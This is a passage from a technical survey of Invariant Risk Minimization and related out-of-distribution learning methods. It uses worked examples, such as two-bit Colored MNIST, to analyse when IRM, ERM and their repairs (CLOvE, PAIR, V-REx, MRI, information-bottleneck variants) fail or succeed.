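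All these methods require a stronger assumption than IRM does. IRM requires the label to have the same relation to the invariant features in every environment, whereas subspace recovery and iterative matching require the invariant features themselves to have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. Suppose one hospital treats more advanced cases than another, so that tumour size varies more among its patients with the disease. A tumour of a given size might still carry the same risk in both hospitals, so IRM could keep tumour size as a feature. ISR-Cov might discard it because the covariance differs between the hospitals. These methods need fewer environments than IRM, but many datasets will violate their assumption.

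When the label has more than two values, the number of environments needed can also be reduced without using covariances. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, showed that with $k$ classes a version of ISR-Mean needs $\lceil d_e/k\rceil + 1$ environments, because each class supplies its own set of mean differences. With 90 spurious dimensions and ten classes, ten environments are enough instead of 91. The proof requires that the spurious means of different classes are not redundant. For regression, which has no classes to compare, their method still needs $d_e+1$ environments.

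Every count so far concerns performance in the worst possible test environment. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) instead considers how many environments a learner must sample to do well on a random new one, which it measures with a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. The difference matters for spurious features, because one that is reliable in 99 hospitals out of 100 does little harm on average but can ruin the predictions in the remaining hospital. A bound for random environments therefore doesn't lower the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. It applies when the places where people will use the model resemble those that supplied its training data, which makes IRM less necessary.

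## Theory with unlimited data: failures that extra environments do not cure

In the linear theory of the previous section, IRM stopped failing once it had enough environments. Kamath and colleagues found failures that persist even with infinitely many training environments and unlimited data in each. One arises because scalar IRM, the basis of IRMv1, imposes a weaker condition than full IRM. Others affect full IRM too.

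### The gap between full and scalar IRM

Take squared loss and treat the output of a predictor $f$ as its own representation. Full invariance then requires, in every environment,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)\,g(f(X))] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } g$$

Among the inputs for which $f$ outputs 0.3, for example, the average label must be 0.3, and likewise for every other output. Scalar IRM, which can only rescale the predictions, checks just the case $g(f)=f$:

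$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)] = 0$$

A predictor can satisfy this by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, as long as the two errors cancel.

The two-bit model shows the harm this can do. Kamath and colleagues lowered its label noise, the rate at which the digit bit $X_1$ differs from the label, from 25% to 10%. They set the colour bit $X_2$ to differ from the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. The digit is now the more reliable clue in both training environments.

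The relevant predictors here have the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Kamath and colleagues call them odd, because flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. Léon Bottou, an author of the original IRM paper, showed how to find the odd solutions by hand. Let $a = \mathbb{E}[X_1Y] = 0.8$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The scalar condition becomes

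$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $w_2(2a\,w_1 - 1) = 0$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is 0 or 0.8. Otherwise $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and substituting this back gives

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}} = \pm 0.331$$

So four odd predictors pass the scalar test.

| Predictor | $w_1$ (digit) | $w_2$ (colour) | Output for digit +1, colour +1 | Output for digit +1, colour −1 |
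|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit-only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Colour-following | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Colour-opposing | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.294 | 0.956 |

Only the zero and digit-only predictors are truly invariant, and full IRM selects the digit-only one. Scalar IRM selects the colour-following predictor, which has the lowest training risk of the four. The losses are again half the mean squared error.

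| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their ERM predictor's test loss is 0.30. It would be 0.28 if colour were wrong 80% of the time. With either figure, scalar IRM is worse than ERM at test, and it is no better in training.

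When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the relation is not invariant. The colour-following predictor outputs 0.294 in both environments, which is too low. When both bits are +1, the average labels are 0.946 and 0.929, and the predictor outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high. When the two errors are weighted by frequency and by the size of the output, they cancel in each environment.

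The failure in this example harms confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. ERM, full IRM and scalar IRM all predict the sign of the digit bit, so all three have 90% test accuracy. More generally, the extra odd solutions under squared loss predict this sign whenever there is any label noise, because $1/(2a)$ then exceeds the size of the colour weight.

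The extra solutions also exist only when $a^2 > 1/2$, which happens when label noise is below 14.6% (or above 85.4%, where the digit reliably predicts the opposite label). For logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure when the noise is below about 7.7%. The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so it lies outside both ranges.

A different choice of loss can create a gap even for an unrestricted classifier. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that in classification the IRM constraint may only require environments to agree on where the probability of a label crosses one half, which happens when the loss counts mistakes. In the two-bit example, the colour bit never changes which label is more common during training, only by how much, and there are no ties. A representation that keeps both bits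 would therefore pass.

### Why more environments and a larger penalty do not help

The scalar condition separates into a part that is the same at every colour rate and a part multiplied by $b$:

$$(w_1^2 + w_2^2 - a\,w_1) + b\,w_2(2a\,w_1 - 1) = 0$$

Both parts are zero for all four solutions, so these solutions pass at every possible colour rate, including the one at test, and no additional environment of this kind can eliminate them. Kamath and colleagues proved that any two distinct colour rates determine the full set of predictors that pass, for both scalar and full IRM.

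Extra environments can still change which of the four predictors has the lowest average risk. A predictor that satisfies the scalar condition has loss $\tfrac12(1 - a\,w_1 - b\,w_2)$. This is $0.25 - 0.165\,b$ for the colour-following predictor and 0.18 for the digit-only one, so the colour-following predictor has the lower loss whenever colour is wrong less than about 28.8% of the time. A thousand training environments with colour error rates below 28% would therefore lead scalar IRM to the same predictor as two would. Scalar IRM selects the digit-only predictor only when the average colour error rate is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and above that range it selects the colour-opposing predictor. An environment in which the colour correlation is reversed would help, but someone who had one would probably not need IRM to discover that colour is unreliable.

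Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ worsens the model's reliance on colour. At $\lambda=0$ the solution is ERM, with a digit weight $w_1$ of 0.692 and a colour weight $w_2$ of 0.246. As $\lambda$ grows, the colour weight rises smoothly towards 0.331. The gradients in the two environments differ by $0.1 \times w_2(1.6\,w_1 - 1)$, and a strong penalty pushes this difference towards zero. At the ERM solution the term in brackets is only 0.107. Lowering the digit weight to 0.625 makes it zero and raises the training risk only slightly, whereas setting the colour weight to zero would raise the risk more. The colour weight then rises to compensate for the lower digit weight.

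These are exact minima, which real training may not reach. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on images in this setting, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM rather than worse.

### Choosing the wrong invariant predictor

Full IRM would solve the problem above, but it can fail in another way when more than one predictor is invariant. IRM then selects the one with the lowest training risk, which may have a higher maximum risk across other environments than another invariant predictor.

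Kamath and colleagues built an example with two features that take the values −1, 0 and +1. The first, $X_1$, takes each value a third of the time. The second, $X_2$, is 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$ and takes each of the other values with probability $1/3 - \theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. The label is −1 or +1, and in every environment

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1] = 0.3\,X_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_2] = 0.3\,X_2$$

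Each feature alone therefore gives an invariant predictor. A correction term makes the label's joint dependence on the two features vary with $\theta$, so no invariant predictor can use both. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a loss of 0.47, and $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$.

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, $X_2$ is non-zero more often than $X_1$, so IRM chooses $0.3X_2$, which has a lower loss than $0.3X_1$. At $\theta=-0.1$, for example, the loss is 0.461, compared with 0.47 for $0.3X_1$. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always 0, and the loss of $0.3X_2$ rises to 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. The loss of $0.3X_1$ is 0.47 in every environment. More training environments with negative $\theta$ would not change IRM's choice.

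ERM does better than IRM in this example. If $\theta$ is just below zero in training, ERM learns about $0.3(X_1+X_2)$, whose loss of $0.44 + 0.09\,\theta$ is lower than that of either invariant predictor in every environment of the family. The relation between the label and the two features does change, but too little to justify discarding one of them. The differences in loss are small and the example is artificial, so it shows only that an invariant predictor can have a higher worst-case risk than one that is not invariant.

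Kamath and colleagues considered a stricter definition of invariance, under which the joint distribution of the label and the representation must be the same in every environment. This definition would select $X_1$, because the distribution of $X_2$ varies. It would also rule out every representation if one hospital had more sick patients than another.

A less strict alternative is to require only equal risk across environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines a minimal invariant-risk predictor as the one with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in all environments. It also analyses EQRM, which minimises a high quantile of the risk across environments. As the quantile approaches 100%, EQRM converges to such a predictor if the model class contains one. In the example, requiring equal risk favours $0.3X_1$ over $0.3X_2$, but it has its own drawback,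 discussed below.

### When invariance extends to new environments

IRM also assumes that a relation that is invariant across training environments stays invariant in test environments. This cannot be true for arbitrary test environments, so Kamath and colleagues studied the case where all environments belong to a family indexed by a parameter $\theta$.

It isn't enough for the family to be continuous, meaning that a small change in $\theta$ produces a small change in the distribution. The paper's counterexample is a path through the two-bit environments. As $\theta$ goes from 0 to $1/4$, label noise stays at 0.1 while the colour rate rises from 0 to 0.3. After that, the colour rate stays at 0.3 while label noise rises from 0.1 towards 1. A learner could train on all of the uncountably many environments with $\theta$ below $1/4$ and correctly conclude that the digit is invariant across them.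 The resulting predictor, $0.8X_1$, has a training loss of 0.18. When label noise reaches 0.9, its loss is 1.46, almost three times that of always predicting zero.

The path has a sharp corner at $\theta=1/4$ that cannot be predicted from the path before it. Analytic families have no such corners. A function is analytic if a power series represents it around every point, so its values on a small interval determine it everywhere. If the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of $\theta$, the parameter set is open and connected, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, then almost any two environments are enough for full IRM, meaning that every predictor invariant across those two is invariant across the whole family.

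The proof relies on the fact that the inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways. A representation groups inputs by giving them the same value, and invariance depends on the average label in each group. As $\theta$ varies, this average either stays constant or changes analytically. If it changes, two randomly chosen values of $\theta$ give the same average with probability zero. Because there are finitely many possible groups, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is also zero, so two environments are almost surely enough to detect every group whose average varies.

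This does not contradict the linear threshold from the previous section, where IRM needed more environments than spurious dimensions, because the Gaussian model has infinitely many possible inputs. For that case, Kamath and colleagues could prove the result only for a set of training environments with positive measure, which is again uncountable. They did not know whether a finite number could suffice. For scalar IRM, their proof needs an uncountable set even when there are finitely many possible inputs.

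The finite result is also weaker in practice than it sounds. The theorem formally applies to digital images, which have finitely many possible inputs, but "almost any two" includes pairs whose averages differ only in the tenth decimal place. That difference is enough to reject a spurious feature when the probabilities are known exactly, but no realistic dataset would reveal it.

### Objectives that repair the relaxation

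Most later work is on closing the gap between scalar and full IRM. The fixes work on the two-bit example, but each requires either more computation or a stronger assumption about the environments.

The most faithful repair uses calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% probability of disease, 70% have the disease. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant in the full sense. Conversely, one can recalibrate any invariant classifier in all the environments at once without raising its squared error in any of them. The colour-following predictor is not calibrated in either training environment. When the bits disagree, its output corresponds to a 65% probability for the label that the digit indicates, but that label is correct 69%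 of the time in one environment and 75% in the other.

Their method, CLOvE, adds a calibration penalty for each environment:

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - p_i)(c_j - p_j)\,k(p_i, p_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence on example $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the number of examples, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two confidences are. With a suitable kernel, errors at different levels of confidence can no longer cancel, and the penalty is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In the two-bit example, the penalty is zero only for the digit-only predictor and the constant predictor, so the ordinary training loss still has to rule out the constant one.

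CLOvE needs no stronger assumption than full IRM, but it is harder to compute. Because its penalty compares pairs of examples, Wald and colleagues had to train in batches of 512 per environment for about 5,000 steps, whereas IRMv1 took 500 steps on the full data. When they made the digit the invariant feature, with label noise of only 5%, the network's error rate in reading digits was nearly as high as the noise, and training had difficulty finding the exact solution. CLOvE also does not reduce the number of environments needed. Its guarantee for linear classifiers on Gaussian features requires more than twice as many environments as spurious dimensions, and it assumes unlimited data. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to multicalibration, which requires calibration to hold under many reweightings of the data.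 Its invariance guarantee covers environments that share the joint distribution of the label and the invariant representation, a condition that Kamath's group had considered too strict for some problems.

Another approach keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds a second one. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats training risk and the IRMv1 penalty as two separate objectives. The colour-following and digit-only predictors both have zero penalty, but the colour-following one has lower training risk. The digit-only predictor is therefore not Pareto optimal (another solution is at least as good on both objectives and better on one), so IRMv1 cannot select it at any penalty weight.

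Chen and colleagues address this by adding V-REx, a penalty on the variance of the risk across environments. Every odd predictor that passes the scalar test has loss $\tfrac12(1 - a\,w_1 - b\,w_2)$, which is the same at different colour rates only if $w_2 = 0$. The colour-following predictor fails because its training losses differ, at 0.15 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues proved that, for two-bit environments with any level of label noise, the combined objective recovers exactly the predictors that are invariant under full IRM.

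The extra penalty makes the optimisation harder. A weighted sum of objectives cannot reach every Pareto optimal solution, so Chen and colleagues used a specialised multi-objective optimiser, PAIR, with relative preferences of 1 for training risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. On a version of Colored MNIST based on the failure case, test accuracy was 73.3% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv1, 81.6% for the two penalties combined with fixed weights, 82.9% for V-REx alone and 83.7% for PAIR. The difference between PAIR and V-REx is well within the spread between runs, so most of the improvement on this task seems to come from V-REx.

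V-REx assumes that the right predictor has the same risk in every environment, which is often false. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes the case in which some inputs are harder to label than others and environments contain different proportions of the hard ones. Even an invariant predictor would have higher risk at a hospital with more ambiguous scans, so V-REx would penalise it. Risk also differs in the regression example from the original IRM paper, where the correct predictor, $X_1$, has an expected squared error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

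Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, replaced the IRM condition. They argued that scalar IRM fails because its condition, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$, does not compare environments directly. Both sides can change between environments as long as they stay equal to each other. For the colour-following predictor, both are 0.70 in one training environment and 0.67 in the other. Their method, MRI, requires the average output given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label given the output. MRI's practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ be equal across environments.

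In the two-bit example, this means $a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$ must be the same for both values of $b$, which forces $w_2=0$. The constraint is linear, so with squared loss and a linear predictor the problem is convex and has no bad local minima. For linear predictors in general, Huh and Baidya proved that MRI removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. Their result does not require Gaussian features, unlike the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved.

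MRI requires that the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features stay the same across environments. The regression example also violates this requirement, because $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI would reject the correct predictor, which scalar IRM finds. V-REx and MRI therefore correct IRM's failure on one standard example but introduce a failure on another.

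A more direct approach is to enlarge the final classifier. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested IRMv0, which penalises the gradient with respect to all the final classifier's weights instead of a single multiplier. They also proposed BLOC-IRM, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and forces them to agree. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) explains that enforcing this agreement takes little computation because it amounts to averaging the classifiers' weights. However, a linear classifier of any dimension allows the same predictors as a scalar one, so these methods can narrow the gap only if the final classifier is non-linear.

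Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.33% for IRMv1 and 68.37% for IRMv0 on the standard Colored MNIST with small training batches. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) likewise found that IRMv1 and several of its successors, including PAIR, were similarly calibrated in the training and test environments of that dataset. These results provide little evidence about the repairs, because with 25% label noise the two-bit version of the task leaves them nothing to repair. Huh and Baidya ran a more informative experiment with 10% label noise, using an optimiser that enforces the constraints more reliably than a fixed penalty. They obtained 91% test accuracy with IRMv1 and 90% with MRI, but the test loss was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI.

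IRMv1 is nevertheless the most widely adopted implementation of IRM, according to *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems that also notes it is difficult to optimise. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) names five later methods that build on IRMv1's penalty, and extrapolates that penalty beyond the training environments. Extrapolation might help when the training environments are too similar, but it could not eliminate the colour-following predictor, whose penalty is zero at every colour rate.

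## Theory with unlimited data: conditions under which both methods give the same predictor

IRM and ERM have the same solution when the relation between the label and the full input is the same in every environment, because the best predictor then satisfies the invariance constraint. In the failures described so far, that relation changed between environments. The shared solution is often the right one, but in classification both methods can rely on the same spurious feature.

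### Covariate shift

Let $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid X^e = x]$ and suppose that $m$ is the same function in every environment. For squared loss, the risk of any predictor $f$ splits into two parts:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[(f(X^e) - m(X^e))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Y^e - m(X^e))^2]$$

The cross term is zero because $Y^e - m(X^e)$ averages to zero for each value of the input. The second part does not depend on $f$, and the first is zero when $f = m$, so $m$ has the lowest possible risk in every environment.

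If the model class contains $m$, then $m$ is an ERM solution. It also satisfies IRM's constraint, since no classifier on top of $m$ could reduce a risk that is already minimal. IRM minimises the same sum of risks as ERM over a smaller set of predictors that still contains $m$, so the two minima are equal. Every solution to either problem agrees with $m$ on the inputs that occur in training.

This argument works with a single environment. It also applies to IRMv1 at every penalty weight, because $m$ has both the lowest risk and zero penalty. Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2020 that both methods reach $m$ in this setting with similar numbers of examples.

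*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) considers a case where $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is an unrelated feature whose distribution varies between environments. It proves that minimising the IRMv1 penalty leads a linear model to use $X_1$ alone. IRMv1 succeeds here but has no advantage over ERM, because least squares also gives $X_2$ a weight of zero.

The condition has to hold for the whole input, so the proof does not extend to what *Weighted Risk Invariance* calls "invariant covariate shift", in which only the invariant features need to keep their relation to the label.

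### When the model class does not contain the right function

Suppose $Y = X^2$ and the model can only multiply $X$ by a number $a$. In one training environment $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the other it is 0 or 2. The best $a$ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. ERM gives $a=1.8$, but only $a=0$ is invariant, so IRM predicts zero for every input. At $X=1$ the squared error is 0.64 for ERM and 1 for IRM, and at $X=2$ it is 0.16 for ERM and 16 for IRM.

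A model class that is too small can also favour IRM. Let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable and $Y = X_1 + (X_1^2 - 1)$, and let $X_2$ be a noisy measurement of $X_1^2 - 1$, with noise variance 1 in one training environment and 3 in the other. The label depends on $X_1$ alone, so this is still covariate shift. But a linear model cannot represent the squared term, so ERM uses $X_2$ as a substitute and learns $X_1 + 0.5X_2$, while IRM learns $X_1$.

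ERM has lower squared error in training (0.75 and 1.25) than IRM (2). If $X_2$ measures $-(X_1^2 - 1)$ with noise variance 1 in a test environment, ERM's error rises to 4.75 and IRM's stays at 2. So under covariate shift, IRM can differ from ERM when the model is too simple, and either method may have the lower error.

### When test inputs lie outside the training range

The proof also does not determine $f$ on inputs that never occur in training. Two predictors can both match $m$ on the training inputs and disagree everywhere else, and the invariance constraint cannot distinguish between them.

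Arjovsky and colleagues raised this problem in their closing dialogue and considered two responses. One is to transform the inputs into features that cover the same range in every training environment, though an appendix discusses the shortcomings of this idea. The other is to assume that the invariant predictor has a simple structure. If the true relation is linear, for example, data with inputs between 0 and 1 determine the prediction for an input of 100. This works for regression, but linear classification is harder.

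### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divided problems according to how much the invariant features reveal about the label. Let $\Phi^*(X)$ be the invariant features. They are fully informative if, in every environment,

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)$$

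The invariant features are fully informative if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. Otherwise they are only partially informative, as in the original Colored MNIST, where the colour carries information about the noisy label that the digit does not.

Fully informative features are common when people label images. An exception would be a picture so blurred that the annotator guesses the animal from the pasture.

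The theory also depends on each feature's support, the set of values it can take. Support overlap means that every value in a test environment also occurs in some training environment, though its frequency may differ. A background seen in 1% of the training pictures could appear in all the test pictures. Overlap can hold for the invariant features, the spurious features, or their combinations. If the training pictures always show cows on grass and camels on sand, a cow on sand is a new combination of familiar features.

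### A two-feature example of joint failure

Suppose the invariant feature $x_1$ and the spurious feature $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. The two features agree 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A classifier predicts the sign of $x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Where it occurs | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Training | 1.5 | Yes |
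| +1 | −1 | Training | 0.5 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | Training | −0.5 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | Training | −1.5 | Yes |
| +1 | −3 | Test only | −0.5 | No |
| −1 | +3 | Test only | 0.5 | No |

The classifier makes no training errors, so it is an ERM solution when the loss is the error rate. No other classifier can do better in either environment, so it also satisfies IRM's constraint and is an IRM solution. The same is true for every classifier of the form $x_1 + c\,x_2$ with $c$ between $-1$ and $1$. If the test environment contains only the last two rows of the table, the classifier with $c = 0.5$ is always wrong and the one with $c = 0$ is always right.

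A change in the correlation alone would not cause errors. If $x_2$ always had the opposite sign to $x_1$ at test but kept its size, the score would still have the right sign. The predictor fails because $x_2$ takes a more extreme value at test than it ever did in training. More training environments in which $x_2$ is $\pm1$ would not help, however often its sign agreed with that of $x_1$.

### When both succeed and when both fail

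Ahuja and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classification with fully informative features. The label is $\mathbf{1}(w^* \cdot Z_{inv} \ge 0)$, flipped with a fixed probability $q < 1/2$. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of the invariant features $Z_{inv}$ and the spurious features $Z_{spu}$. The theorem assumes that both kinds of feature are bounded in training, a gap separates the invariant features of the two classes, and the invariant features satisfy support overlap.

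If every combination of features at test time also occurs in training, both methods succeed. Some of their solutions use spurious features, but all the solutions give the same predictions on the combinations that can occur. If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values at test time, both methods fail.

"Fail" here means that the set of solutions contains bad classifiers, as in the two-feature example, though a training algorithm might still find a good one. The two methods have the same set of solutions, so any difference between them in practice would have to come from the optimiser or from a loss other than the error rate.

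Without overlap for the invariant features, no algorithm has a guarantee. Suppose there are two invariant features, with $z_1 = \pm1$ and $z_2$ between $-1$ and $1$ in training. The rules "sign of $z_1$" and "sign of $z_1 + 0.5z_2$" give the same label to every training example but disagree at the point $(1,-3)$, so an algorithm that classifies this point correctly under one rule must misclassify it under the other. Ahuja and colleagues showed that this happens whenever a gap separates the classes and there are at least two bounded invariant features. Their proof extends to partially informative features.

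This impossibility result is about the worst possible test environment. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) replaces overlap with the weaker condition that every linear classifier that is optimal on the invariant features in training is also optimal on them at test. In the example above, the point $(5,0)$ lies outside the training range, but every line through the origin that separates the training data classifies it correctly.

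### Why regression is easier

Squared loss removes the ambiguity in the two-feature example. If the model must predict the number $x_1$ rather than its sign, least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0, and no other pair of weights fits as well. Any weight on $x_2$ would cause errors on the 10% or 20% of examples where the features disagree. These errors don't affect the error rate as long as the score has the right sign.

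When the true relation is linear and the invariant features are fully informative, both ERM and IRM recover the relation without support overlap, as long as the training inputs vary in every direction. When the invariant features are only partially informative, ERM is biased, but IRM is guaranteed to recover it if there are enough sufficiently varied environments.

However, fitting class labels by least squares does not work in general. When the invariant features take many values, the label is a step function of them, which a linear model cannot represent. A spurious feature could then help approximate the step, as $X_2$ did for the squared term earlier.

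### The information-bottleneck remedy

In the two-feature example, the spurious feature is redundant. The information bottleneck is a principle for removing redundancy: keep what is needed to predict the label and compress everything else. Ahuja and colleagues added it to IRM by choosing, among the accurate invariant predictors, the one whose output has the lowest entropy:

$$\min_{w,\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} H^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \le r \ \text{ and } w \text{ optimal on } \Phi \text{ in every } e$$

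Here $H^e$ is the entropy of the predictor's score in environment $e$, and $r$ is the highest acceptable average risk. This method is called IB-IRM, or IB-ERM without the invariance constraint.

In the example, the score $x_1$ takes two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The score $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ takes four values, with an entropy of 1.47 bits in the first environment and 1.72 in the second. Both scores predict every training label, so the lower-entropy rule selects $x_1$. The score $x_2$ also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, so the limit on risk rules it out.

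The general proof assumes that $Z_{spu} = AZ_{inv} + W$ in training, where $W$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of $Z_{inv}$. A score with weights $a$ and $b$ on the two groups of features is then

$$a \cdot Z_{inv} + b \cdot Z_{spu} = (a + bA)\cdot Z_{inv} + b\cdot W$$

Suppose we drop the last term, $b \cdot W$. If the original score had the right sign for every value of the noise, it had the right sign even when $b \cdot W$ pushed in the wrong direction, so the remaining part must have the right sign on its own. Dropping the term also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise strictly raises it. Any accurate predictor with weight on the spurious features therefore has higher entropy than an equally accurate one without that weight. The theorem still needs support overlap for the invariant features, and it sets $r$ to the label-noise rate $q$, which is rarely known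 in practice.

Minimising entropy without an invariance constraint can select a spurious feature. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two random invariant bits, with some noise, and a spurious bit matches the label more often in training than the exclusive-or does. The spurious bit also has lower entropy than the pair of invariant bits, so IB-ERM would select it. The invariance constraint excludes the spurious bit if its accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues also built an example that needs both constraints, in which invariance removes a spurious feature generated from the label and the entropy objective removes another generated from the invariant feature.

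### What the experiments found

Entropy is hard to optimise directly, so the practical method penalises the variance of the model's output or of an internal layer. This works because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers the upper limit on entropy. The following figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Task | Invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
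|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cows and camels, 3 environments | Full | 58 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Synthetic cows and camels, 6 environments | Full | 63 | 54 | 98 | 57 |
| Colored MNIST with covariate shift | Full | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | Full | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |
| Terra Incognita, one test location | Full | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Original Colored MNIST | Partial | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |

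IB-ERM beat ERM on all five tasks with fully informative features, while IRM had no consistent advantage. This fits the theory, although classifying COCO and Terra Incognita as fully informative assumes that annotators ignored the background. On the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, IB-ERM closed only about 30% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on images with shuffled colours, which reached 99.0%.

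Ahuja and colleagues recommended IB-IRM when the kind of problem is unknown, because it has a guarantee for both kinds. The experiments support this only weakly. IB-IRM lost nearly all its advantage on the synthetic task when the number of environments rose from three to six, and it did worse than IB-ERM on COCO. On the original Colored MNIST, it worked only when the experimenters tuned it on data from the test environment. With tuning on the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. IB-ERM's 50.2% on that dataset is no better than guessing between two classes.

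The entropy penalty might help partly by speeding up training. With exponential loss on separable data like the two-feature example, gradient descent eventually stops relying on the spurious feature, but very slowly. In one setting that Ahuja and colleagues calculated, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls to 0.001 with the penalty but is still at least 0.09 without it after the same training time.

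### When the simpler feature is the wrong one

The bottleneck helps when the spurious feature is an unnecessary addition to the invariant feature, but its preference for simplicity does harm when the spurious feature can replace the invariant one altogether. Deng and Jia constructed an example in which the invariant feature takes the values $\pm2$, $\pm3$ and $\pm4$ with equal probability, and its sign is the label. The spurious feature is $\pm1$ in one training environment and $\pm0.5$ in the other, always with the same sign as the label.

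Both features predict perfectly in training. The spurious feature has an entropy of 1 bit and the invariant feature has 2.58 bits, so IB-IRM selects the spurious one. Its sign is reversed at test, so the error rate is 100%. Each feature's test values all occur in training, and only their combinations are new, so overlap in each feature separately is not enough to protect ERM, IRM or IB-IRM.

Deng and Jia's method works with a single environment but requires counterfactual information about how the label would change if a feature changed. Other methods combine similar components without needing this information. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses mutual-information terms suited to deep networks. *Conditional entropy minimization principle* extends the idea to non-linear classifiers and proves that the method filters out spurious features under certain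 assumptions.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) warns that compression to a minimal representation may also discard information about the invariant features. For example, if two invariant features always coincide in training, one of them looks redundant, but the model may need it in an environment where they no longer coincide.

### A weaker condition for average performance

Covariate shift requires the whole conditional distribution of the label to stay the same, which is more than a classifier needs. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, studied the average error on a random new environment. They compared the best classifier that sees only the input with the best one that also sees metadata about the environment, such as the name of the hospital. The difference between their error rates lies between two bounds:

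$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{disagree}}\right] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P(\text{disagree})$$

Here $M$ is the metadata, "disagree" means that the two classifiers give different predictions, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given the input and metadata. The metadata therefore don't help if each input has the same most likely label whatever the metadata, even when that label's probability varies from 60% to 90%.

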